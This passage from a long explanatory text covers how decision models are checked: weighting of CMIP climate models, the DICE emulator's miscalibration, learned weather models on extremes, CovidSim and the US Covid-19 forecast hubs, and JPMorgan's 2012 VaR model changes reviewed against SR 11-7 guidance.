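Some of the hot models simulated clouds better than their predecessors by other measures, so their makers couldn't simply dismiss the result. NCAR's CESM2 has a sensitivity of about 5.2°C. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues gave it a harder test by simulating the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2 Through Simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum* (2021). The simulated world was more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial one, while evidence such as ocean sediments suggests a difference of 5–7°C. The NCAR scientists on the team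 concluded that their own model's future warming was probably too large as well.

Earlier IPCC reports relied heavily on the average and spread of the CMIP models' projections, counting each model equally. *Climate Change 2021* combined the projections with observed warming and the IPCC's own estimate of climate sensitivity, which drew on cloud physics, the temperature record and ancient climates. The hot models stayed in the archive but had less influence on the headline figures.

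Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) show how much weighting can matter in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. Under a scenario of very high emissions, the unweighted models warmed by 4.1°C on average between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. Giving less weight to models that matched past observations poorly, and to near-duplicates, brought this down to 3.7°C. The team tried its method first on a question with a known answer. It treated one older model at a time as if it were the real world, weighted the others by that model's "past" and checked the result against its "future". The forecasts improved by about 17% on average. (The scenario itself has since aged. Dingley and colleagues report that the group designing the CMIP7 scenarios now considers emissions that high implausible.)

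Many researchers nevertheless kept averaging all the CMIP6 models. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*. They suggested either leaving out models whose warming falls outside the IPCC's likely range or studying what happens at a given level of warming, regardless of when each model reaches it. The second suggestion applies Parker's argument. A hot model might predict the right increase in heavy rain per degree of warming but reach the extra degree in 2045, although the best evidence suggests 2060. The town engineer could use that model to choose the pipe, but not to decide how soon to install it.

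### Shared code and the value of agreement

Agreement among thirty climate models is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent ones, because modelling centres borrow from each other. Australia's ACCESS models use an atmosphere model from the UK Met Office, and several centres have built on code from NCAR. In CMIP7, the code for the German AWI-ESM3 model is hosted with that of the European model EC-Earth, except for the ocean component, according to the DKRZ report. A mistake in the code they share could therefore affect both.

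A simple formula gives an idea of the effect. Suppose n models have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The average of all n is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.1. With 60 models it is 3.2, and no number of further models would bring it above 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the true figure for the climate of 2080, because that requires knowing the errors.

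Models that share no code can still be correlated, because they have grid boxes too large to resolve individual clouds, use the same ozone file and are tuned to the same temperature record. Related models can also give different answers. The Norwegian model NorESM2 took much of its atmosphere from CESM2, yet its climate sensitivity is about 2.5°C, half that of CESM2. Shared ancestry is therefore a useful warning about double counting but a poor substitute for comparing how the models behave, so Brunner and colleagues measured similarity from the models' output.

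### Choosing a carbon price against an emulator

The best-known economic planner for climate policy is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys part of what the economy produces. Cutting emissions costs money now and avoids damage later. The software searches for the path of emission cuts that gives people the greatest total welfare over several centuries, with later welfare counting for less. It also calculates the carbon tax that would produce those cuts.

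That search needs a very fast climate model. Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2021) note in *The climate in climate economics* that CESM2 takes more than 3,000 processor-hours to simulate one year. Simulating a thousand candidate paths of a century each would therefore take more than 300 million processor-hours. DICE instead uses an emulator with a handful of equations, which describe carbon moving between three boxes (the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean) and heat moving between two layers.

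In the heat equations, T is the surface warming, D the warming of the deep ocean and F the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap:

C × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

C_D × dD/dt = γ(T − D)

C and C_D are the amounts of heat needed to warm each layer by a degree, λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and γ is how easily heat passes into the deep ocean. The eventual warming is F/λ, and the other numbers affect only how fast the planet warms.

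Dietz, Rezai and colleagues compared such emulators with climate scientists' models in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (2021). In an earlier draft, Dietz and colleagues wrote that the emulators' delay between emissions and warming was much too long, and that most of the emulators left out feedbacks in the carbon cycle, by which a warmer world absorbs less of the carbon that people emit. Both faults make the recommended carbon price too low. In the journal version, the economists advised bringing the climate side of economic models into line with current science.

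### Two faults that partly cancelled

Folini and colleagues, a team of three economists and a climate scientist, took the 2016 version of DICE and gave it four tests that are routine in climate science but not in economics. They used two to recalibrate the emulator and kept two for checking the result:

| Test | Used for |
|---|---|
| Add 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air at once and follow how much remains | Calibrating the carbon boxes |
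| Quadruple carbon dioxide at once and follow the temperature | Calibrating the heat layers |
| Raise carbon dioxide by 1% a year until it doubles after 70 years | Checking the heat layers |
| Simulate the past and four future scenarios | Checking the emulator as a whole |

DICE-2016 left too much carbon dioxide in the air and, separately, warmed too slowly when carbon dioxide rose. With its published settings, about 60% of the carbon from a sudden release is still in the air a century later, compared with an average of about 41% in the detailed models that Folini and colleagues took as their target.

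For the second fault, suppose carbon dioxide doubles overnight and then stays constant. With DICE-2016's settings, and with settings fitted to the average CMIP5 model, the equations above give:

| Years after the doubling | Warming in DICE-2016 | Warming with average CMIP5 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7°C | 1.7°C |
| 50 | 2.2°C | 2.0°C |
| 100 | 2.7°C | 2.2°C |
| Eventually | 3.1°C | 3.1°C |

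A reviewer who checked only the climate sensitivity would have passed DICE-2016, because the last row matches. But the model warms at the wrong speed because its upper layer needs nearly seven times as much heat per degree as it should and passes heat to the deep ocean about an eighth as easily. The surface therefore warms too slowly at first and later gets too warm. Economists had often explored climate uncertainty by changing only the sensitivity, and Folini and colleagues show that this gives significantly different carbon costs from a full recalibration.

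With high emissions, the two faults partly offset each other, and DICE-2016's temperatures stay within the range of the CMIP5 models. On the lower-emissions path that the planner recommends, its temperatures rise above that range and exceed even those of the version recalibrated to match one of the hottest CMIP5 models. This is probably because the slow start matters less as the decades pass, while the surplus carbon remains. A validator who tested the emulator only on a future without climate policy could therefore have approved it, and the planner would then have used it outside the tested range.

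It isn't model exploitation as in the Doom game, though, because the error made deep cuts look less effective than they are.

### How far the price moved

The social cost of carbon is the total future damage from one extra tonne of emissions, valued in today's money. In DICE's optimum it equals the carbon tax. When Folini and colleagues recalibrated the emulator to the average of the detailed models, the cost and the recommended cuts barely changed, but projected long-term warming fell by about one degree. Someone who looked only at the cost might therefore miss how much the faults had affected the warming projection.

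Errors in the timing of warming matter when someone changes the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $100 in ten years is worth $82 today at 2% a year and $68 at 4%. If the same loss comes in fifty years, it is worth $37 today at 2% and $14 at 4%. Both teams found that an emulator that delays warming therefore makes the carbon price depend too much on the discount rate. People have argued for decades about how that rate should affect climate policy, and Folini and colleagues attribute a large part of its effect in DICE-2016 to the miscalibrated climate model.

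The choice of climate model also affects the social cost of carbon. Folini and colleagues made nine versions of the emulator, combining a low, middle and high case for the carbon boxes with the same for the heat layers. In a simplified economy, the social cost of carbon varied by a factor of four between versions that climate scientists consider plausible. This result assumes that damage grows with the square of the temperature, so if one model warms twice as much as another, an extra tonne adds twice the warming and each bit of warming does twice the damage. A different damage formula would give a different spread, and there is much less evidence for any of these formulas than there is about warming.

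The two teams disagree about the remedy. Folini and colleagues read Dietz and colleagues as calling for economists to replace the climate equations, and reject this because the old equations work once they have the right numbers. Their case is strong for the heat layers, since climate scientists use equations of the same form. They concede that no perfect fit is possible for the carbon boxes. In DICE-2016, carbon leaves the air at rates that don't depend on how much people have emitted. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* replaced that part with the carbon cycle of FAIR, an emulator in which removal slows as emissions and temperatures rise. FAIR seems the safer choice if a planner may consider paths with very high emissions.

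A good fit to CMIP shows only agreement with other models. Folini and colleagues calibrated to CMIP5 because CMIP6 was too new, so the new models that project the most warming did not affect their carbon price. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) again uses the average of more than ten models as its main target for the carbon cycle.

From 2010, US agencies used such prices to value emissions in their regulations, taking an equally weighted average of the results from DICE and two similar models. The Environmental Protection Agency moved to a version of FAIR in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group responsible for the official figure, which showed that an elected politician could end the use of these models without finding an error in them.

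### Learned weather and climate models

Neural networks offer another way to get a fast model. Systems such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learned from about four decades of reconstructed global weather and beat the leading physics-based forecasts on many standard scores. Those scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, but a planner mainly needs to know how a learned model behaves in conditions missing from its training data.

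Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the network FourCastNet on data with every hurricane and typhoon of category 3 or above removed, then tested them on category 5 storms (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). These versions forecast everyday global weather about as accurately as the normal one, but they couldn't forecast the strongest storms accurately. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model may therefore handle an event that is new to a region if its training data includes similar events from other regions, and fail if it doesn't.

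*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used real record-breaking events instead of deleted storms. For record heat, cold and wind, the European weather centre's physics-based forecast had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned system, FuXi, at nearly all lead times. The learned systems underestimated temperatures during record heat, and the error was larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Newer systems may do better, but a warming climate will keep producing heat outside the range of past data.

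ClimateBench, a public benchmark, is an easier test than this for learned climate emulators. They train on one low-emission and two higher-emission futures from a climate model, then predict a future in between, so even a perfect score would mainly show that an emulator can fill a gap between known futures. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found that a simple method, which multiplies a fixed map of local changes by the amount of global warming, beat a network with about 100 million parameters on three of the benchmark's four variables.

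A planner looking for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target may well choose something outside that gap, such as letting warming pass the target and then removing carbon dioxide from the air. CMIP7 includes a scenario of this kind, in which emissions fall below zero. The builder of an emulator could leave that scenario out of the training data and test the emulator on it, preferably with someone else holding the climate models' results. But no one has been able to check those models against a planet that is cooling because people removed carbon dioxide.

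## Epidemic models in the Covid-19 pandemic

Epidemiologists can check a forecast of next month's deaths within weeks, but a model that helps a government choose a policy is harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened under the policies the government rejected. In Britain, outsiders examined the best-known Covid-19 model only after ministers had acted on its results. In the United States, dozens of teams published forecasts every week, and anyone could score them.

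### CovidSim and the report of March 2020

CovidSim simulates individual people who infect each other at home, work, school and university. A user can switch on measures such as closing schools or isolating the sick, and see how the predicted deaths change. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London adapted CovidSim from a program they had written around 2005 to plan for pandemic flu.

On 16 March 2020 the team published Report 9, a comparison of possible measures. The model suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if nobody acted. The University of Cambridge notes that people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. Report 9 also tested rules for switching measures on and off. Under one rule, schools closed and people kept their distance once more than 60 new patients a week entered intensive care, and the measures paused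 when the number fell below 15.

Ministers had other models to compare with Imperial's, but no outsider could run Imperial's model because the code had not been released. Its builders had designed it for another purpose, as with the loan model in the West Coast rail competition. There was also very little data to validate it with, because doctors had first seen the disease only a few months earlier.

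### What each check of CovidSim tested

The first checks were of the code. The original was a single file of about 15,000 lines. Before its release, programmers including John Carmack, a well-known video game developer, helped tidy it up. He found and fixed bugs, mostly in unused parts of the program, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. The team published a rewritten version in the spring. Some software engineers called it "a buggy mess", as Chawla (2020) reports in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*. Another critic said it looked "horrible" but that this was to be expected from scientists who aren't software specialists. Untidy code makes mistakes more likely and harder to find, but it doesn't show that a particular result is wrong.

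Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, then checked whether the results could be repeated. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. He ran the rewritten code with Imperial's own scripts, and his output was identical to the files Ferguson had generated with the same code. Most of the numbers were within 5% of those printed in Report 9. Imperial attributed the small differences to changes to the program, slightly different population files, and averaging ten runs where the report had used one. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate on 29 May, ten weeks after the report.

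Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so if Imperial had entered the wrong infectious period, he would have reproduced the wrong results. He also tested the rewritten program, not the one that had produced the report. Researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań later ran the original program and matched the published results exactly, but only on a particular cloud computing service and not on a Linux machine.

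The same researchers then measured how far uncertainty about the inputs affects predicted deaths. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of them unused for Covid-19. With advice from Imperial, the researchers tried varying 60, narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

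- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- how far social distancing reduces contacts
- the delay before sick people isolate

Among the inputs the researchers varied, a few caused most of the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the inputs averaged about 20% of their mean. For predicted deaths, it was 61% of the mean in the first scenario and 39% in the second, so the model amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second. Report 9 had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

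Even these wide ranges did not match the deaths the UK recorded. The simulated epidemics grew too slowly at the start, and recorded deaths were well above the range in the first scenario. However, Report 9 did not claim to forecast deaths over the following months. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, repeated the calculations that ministers had in March. An earlier draft of that paper, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, concluded that the model would have forecast well if Imperial had assumed a higher R0, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune.

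That judgement was made with hindsight, and the 1996 blackout showed that engineers can adjust two quite different models to fit the same event. But the error in R0 probably didn't mislead ministers about whether to act, since a faster-spreading virus makes inaction worse. CovidSim may therefore have been adequate for that decision but not for predicting the number of deaths. Nobody can test the estimate of half a million deaths, because it was for a country that took no measures.

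### Forecasts on the public record

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in a common format. The hub stored the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so no team could revise a bad one unnoticed. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and any code. Unlike CODECHECK, the hub compared predictions with events and did not check the programs.

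Teams gave ranges as well as single numbers. The usual measure of error is the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the middle forecast with a term for each range. For a 95% range, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time, that term is

0.025 × (width of the range) + (distance by which the outcome falls outside it).

Suppose one team predicts between 100 and 200 deaths and another predicts between 140 and 160. If 150 people die, the first team's term is 2.5 and the second's is 0.5. Lower is better, so the second team does slightly better. If 210 die, the terms are 12.5 and 50.5, and the second team does much worse. A team can expect its best score by reporting the range it really believes.

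Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a baseline that simply repeated the latest week's count with a range around it. Another was the hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week. The table gives the results for the 50 states, for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, including the three best models and the one with the largest error:

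| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

Nine of the 27 models other than the ensemble did no better than repeating last week's number. The ensemble's lead over the best single model was small, but in April 2020 nobody knew which model that would be. A health department that kept switching to whichever model had recently been most accurate would have been subject to the optimizer's curse. The ensemble was rarely the most accurate model for a given state and week, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

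The evaluation's many co-authors include forecasters and CDC staff, so they were partly assessing their own work. The public archive reduces this problem because critics can recompute the scores.

All the models had trouble when the trend changed, generally predicting too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges. Forecasts four weeks ahead had 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their 20-week errors were about three to four times their one-week errors, mostly because they had underestimated how much deaths might rise.

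These failures came when hospitals most needed warning. But Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring models only on turning points would be a mistake, because it would favour a model that predicts a dramatic change every week.

### Why scenario projections are harder to score

A government that wants to know what would happen if it offered boosters to everyone needs a projection under stated assumptions, not just a forecast of deaths. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, asked several teams to project the same four scenarios. In a typical round, the scenarios combined either high or low vaccination with either a more transmissible or a less transmissible variant, and the projections covered the next three to twelve months.

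If 20,000 people enter hospital when a projection gave 10,000, the model may be bad, or vaccination may have been lower than the scenario assumed. A projection can also be close by luck, when an error in the assumptions cancels an error in the model. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate errors in the models from errors in the assumptions. They dropped the weeks after an unforeseen variant reached half of US infections, then kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the material to score.

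New variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The hub cancelled another round before release because Omicron had arrived. In the weeks not affected by these variants, about 79% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges, compared with around 40% for a typical single model. The ensemble had 39–58% less error than a model that assumed no change, but more error than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use newer data. It correctly projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising.

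The scenarios that best matched reality did not always give the best projections. In 18 of 42 comparisons, other scenarios or later weeks scored better, which suggests that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues propose rerunning the models afterwards with the true vaccination rates and variants to test the models themselves more cleanly.

For a planner, though, the difference between scenarios matters most. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions with boosters and 14,000 without. The government offers boosters, and 10,000 people are admitted. The first projection was accurate, but this result does not test the claim that boosters prevented 4,000 admissions. Two of the hub's rounds informed the 2022 American decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages, a kind of use that Howerton and colleagues say their evaluation does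 not assess.

Officials could get some evidence by introducing a measure in similar counties on different, randomly chosen dates, much as Amazon tried its ordering system on randomly chosen products. Infections cross county lines, which would make the counties harder to compare, and someone would have to justify making the later counties wait.

### The best plan and a week's delay

In the examples so far, people chose which policies to compare. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, instead calculated the best possible policy for a simple epidemic model. The government in the model can restrict contacts for a fixed time, such as 28 days, and aims to minimize the peak number of people infected at once.

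In the model, S is the share of people who can still catch the disease and I the share who are infectious. They change according to

dS/dt = −bβSI

dI/dt = bβSI − γI

Here β is how readily the disease spreads, γ is the rate of recovery, and b is the policy, which ranges from 1 (no restrictions) to 0 (no transmission). R0 is β/γ. Morris and colleagues used an R0 of 3 and an average infectious period of 14 days, so γ is 1/14 per day.

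The best policy has two phases. The government first restricts contacts just enough to hold infections steady, while people continue to catch the disease, recover and become immune. It then stops all transmission for the remaining days. With 28 days of restrictions, peak infections fall from about 30% of the population to under 15%. A single fixed level of restriction does almost as well if the government picks the right level and starts it on the right day.

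Stopping all transmission for the full 28 days is a little worse, but simple enough to calculate by hand. While an epidemic runs unchecked, the quantity I + S − ln(S)/R0 stays constant. It starts at 1, when almost everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when S has fallen to 1/R0, so with an R0 of 3 the peak is

1 − 1/3 − ln(3)/3 = 0.30.

During 28 days without transmission, S stays the same and I shrinks to e⁻², or 13.5%, of its starting value. The constant quantity drops by 0.865 × I, and the later peak drops by the same amount:

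later peak = 0.30 − 0.865 × I,

where I is the share infected on the day the measures start. If the government starts early, few people are infected, so the measures remove little and a large second wave follows. If it starts late, infections are already high. The best day is the one on which I equals the later peak, which happens at 16%.

The second column below shows what happens if the government misses that day by a week. The third column adds a weak measure that cuts contacts by a quarter throughout the epidemic, which lowers R0 to 2.25. Timing in each column is relative to that column's own best day.

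| 28 days without transmission | Peak share infected | Peak with contacts also cut by a quarter throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 19.5% |
| A week early | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| On the best day | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| A week late | 25.5% | 14.6% |

Acting a week late loses about two-thirds of the benefit. Infections are still growing fast on the best day to act, and in this example they rise from 16% to 25.5% of the population in the following week. A government whose tests miss a third of infections could therefore be about a week late without knowing it. Acting too early loses less of the benefit and leaves time to correct the mistake before the second wave.

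The weak measure alone gives a lower peak than 28 days of total suppression at the wrong time. It slows the epidemic, so a week's error in timing matters less. However, people have to keep it up for months, and the calculation does not account for that burden. Morris and colleagues warn that "naive optimization is dangerous" and recommend acting early and strongly, with sustained measures if possible.

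This differs from model exploitation because the plan fails even though every equation is correct. A planner that treats today's infection count as exact and the start date as certain will pick a plan that depends on both being right. Scoring each plan over a range of start dates and infection counts would work better. If a government is equally likely to act a week early, on time or a week late, total suppression gives an average peak of 21.6%, not the 16.1% the planner predicted.

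Morris and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple so that nobody could blame the fragility on a complicated assumption. The percentages are only illustrative, because real epidemics spread unevenly and no government can stop all transmission. But the timing problem comes from rapid growth, and a more detailed model would not remove it.

### When people respond to the forecast

A forecast can change the course of an epidemic, unlike that of a hurricane. Suppose a health department predicts 1,000 hospital admissions next month. People read about the forecast and stay at home, and only 600 patients arrive. The forecast scores badly, although it may have prevented 400 admissions.

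In principle, the department can allow for the response. Suppose that every 100 admissions in the published forecast F lead people to prevent 40. Then

actual admissions = 1,000 − 0.4 × F.

If the department publishes 714, about 714 people are admitted, and the forecast is right. But to find that number, the department has to know the 0.4, which depends on how frightened, tired or trusting people are that month. The more accurate forecast prevents fewer admissions than the alarming one, so a department that wants low admissions has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people stop believing its forecasts.

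People also respond to the epidemic without reading any forecast. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) presents a model in which transmission changes as people adjust their behaviour. In the model, a fairly small adjustment delayed the peak by up to 50%. People's response can also make an epidemic worse. The Scenario Modeling Hub badly underestimated the Delta wave of 2021, and Howerton and colleagues think one reason may be that people had relaxed during the quiet early summer.

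A policy can invalidate the model it was based on in the same way. Planners might assume that a third lockdown will halve contacts because the first one did, but people may follow it less strictly. The effect of distancing on contacts was among the three most influential inputs in CovidSim, and it depends on how people behave as much as on the virus.

Governments tended to close schools when cases were rising, so a neural network trained only on past data might predict that closing schools causes more cases. Correcting this would require data from places that closed schools for reasons unrelated to case numbers, or an explicit model of why officials acted.

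The Forecast Hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams made assumptions about both. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Institutions that outlasted the emergency

At the start of the pandemic, American state and local health departments had few modellers of their own and improvised partnerships with universities. The CDC has since set up a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and Insight Net, a national network of academic, public and private partners. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025), by members of that network, advises health departments to distinguish between forecasts and scenarios. Because the CDC is a federal agency, this work depends on federal budgets, like much of American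 climate modelling.

Forecasting and scenario hubs for several diseases now use shared software called the hubverse. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025) explains that it handles data processing, evaluation and ensemble building, so a new hub doesn't have to write its own code for these tasks. With it, the Covid-19 hub could probably have opened even earlier in 2020. In a recent survey, 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next public health emergency.

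Software can score a forecast of deaths as soon as the deaths are counted. Scoring a scenario projection first requires someone to decide which scenario came closest to what happened, preferably someone who did not build any of the models.

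## Bank models and the rules for managing their risk

A bank can profit from an error in its own risk model. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and to hold more of it against riskier assets. Large banks may use their own models to estimate some of these risks. If a model's estimate is half the true risk, the bank can make more loans or pay more to shareholders with the same capital. American supervisors published detailed guidance on checking such models in 2011 and replaced it with looser guidance in April 2026.

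### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades its London staff had made, mostly in three months. The press called the trader Bruno Iksil the "London Whale" because he held such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. He worked for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invests deposits the bank has not lent out. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators, Senator Carl Levin summarises the findings of an investigation he led into the trades.

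In December 2011, JPMorgan's senior managers told the bank's Chief Investment Office to cut its risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates these by multiplying each asset's value by a risk weight, and its capital requirement is a percentage of the total. Ina Drew, who ran the office, noted that the bank wanted regulators to accept a plan to buy back more of its shares.

The CIO could have sold some of its positions, but its traders estimated that this would cost $400 million to $516 million. Changing the models was much cheaper. Javier Martin-Artajo, the CIO's head of credit and equity trading, proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by $7 billion by changing three models and by only $2 billion by changing the positions. A presentation the next month put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under one the CIO was developing. If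 a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the lower figure reduces the capital it needs by about $1.9 billion. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who supplied the lower figure, later told investigators it was "not realistic" because the bank might well have rejected his changes.

One of the three models calculated value at risk, or VaR, a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5% or 1%. JPMorgan also used VaR to limit how much risk its traders could take. In January 2012, the CIO exceeded its own limit and the limit for the entire bank for four consecutive days. Its staff rushed a new VaR model through approval instead of reducing the positions. Hagan said he had built the model in two months under pressure. JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved it despite open questions about how it worked and how the CIO would run it.

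The CIO had expected the new model to lower its VaR by 44%, and on the first day VaR fell by 50%. The traders could now buy more. The face value of their contracts tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion, in the first three months of the year. This larger portfolio would have breached both limits under the old model but breached neither under the new one. When the bank went back to the old model in May, the CIO's VaR nearly doubled.

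Hagan defended a lower number by telling investigators that, under the old model, losses should have exceeded VaR on at least five days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If that description is right, an accurate model would have had a chance of 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million, of going a year without such a day, so the old model was almost certainly too cautious about the portfolio at that time. But he was describing the model used for regulation, and Levin reports that JPMorgan set that one at one day in 100. The chance is then 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%, and a year without such a day would be only weak evidence that the model was too cautious.

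### The spreadsheet error

The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff entered the trading data by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that JPMorgan's own investigation found a formula error that lowered the VaR. The formula was meant to measure how much certain rates had changed, including hazard rates, which represent how likely a company is to default. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum.

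Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2% to 4%. The 2-point change is 67% of the average, 3%, but only 33% of the sum, 6%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so mistakenly dividing by the sum halved every relative change and made the rates look half as volatile as they were.

A programmer could have found the error by working through one line of the spreadsheet. But the traders wanted a lower VaR, and they would probably have looked for the error the same day if it had doubled the VaR instead. The employee who ran the model also reported to the man who had built it.

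### A warning and an "arbitrary" formula

JPMorgan had a clear warning from another model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, at a 99% confidence level. At the end of February 2012, its estimate for the CIO was $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure of seven weeks earlier. A senior CIO risk manager called the result "garbage". The head of the team that had built the model defended it and pointed out that the CIO had added $33 billion of credit derivatives in those weeks. Levin argues that the bank could still have prevented the disastrous trades of late March if it had taken the result seriously.

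The risk manager later agreed that the model had been accurate, since the CIO lost almost exactly that amount. The model may even have underestimated the risk, because a loss at the 99% level should be very rare even in bad markets, and Levin notes that credit markets were fairly calm that year.

The CIO also tried to arrange its portfolio to reduce its capital requirement. Some of its derivatives went into a "tranche" book and others into an "index" book, and a different model set the capital for each. Hagan suggested splitting the positions between the books to minimize the total capital required. In an email to colleagues he described this as "automatically finding the best results of an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Several colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing, and the bank's analysts then helped him split the positions. JPMorgan let the CIO choose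 the first split this way and assign each new trade to whichever book gave the better result, but did not let it move positions afterwards.

A planner does much the same thing when it searches a world model for the highest score. But Hagan knew the formula did not measure the bank's real risk, while the controller in Doom could not tell the learned game from the real one. A bank that lowers its capital this way still bears the losses. The CIO became especially exposed because the VaR model that lowered its capital requirement was related to the one that limited its trading.

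### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

JPMorgan had a model review group and official guidance on how to review models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, nine months before the January approval. The OCC supervises national banks, including JPMorgan's main one. The guidance covered both the models the bank had built and those it had bought.

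Under SR 11-7, a bank should keep an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. People who neither built nor use a model, and have no stake in the verdict, should generally validate it. Developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The bank should review every model at least once a year. Validation had three parts:

- To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence for them.
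- Through ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that it has implemented the model properly, that people use it as intended, and that it still works when markets or products change. This can include comparing it with another model.
- In outcomes analysis, the validator compares the model's estimates with what happened. Backtesting is one form of this.

SR 11-7 used "validation" for all three. An engineer might call part of the monitoring "verification", because the spreadsheet did not do what its designer intended. Levin's investigators also charted the results of the old and new VaR models together and found that the old one gave a much more accurate picture of the risk. The bank could have made this simple comparison each day.

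The guiding principle was "effective challenge", in which informed and objective people criticise a model and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the attachment to SR 11-7, explains that this takes incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers lack the right incentive if their bonuses depend on the traders' profits, competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and influence if the traders can ignore them.

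The agencies also warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that benefit them. This can make a risk estimate too low without anyone cheating. If a bank tries ten equally good, unbiased models and adopts the one with the lowest VaR, that estimate will probably be too low. This is the optimizer's curse, except that the bank picks the lowest estimate instead of the highest. A reviewer who sees only the chosen model will find nothing wrong with it, so the reviewer should ask how many models the developers tried and why they rejected the others.

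### What the examiners found at JPMorgan

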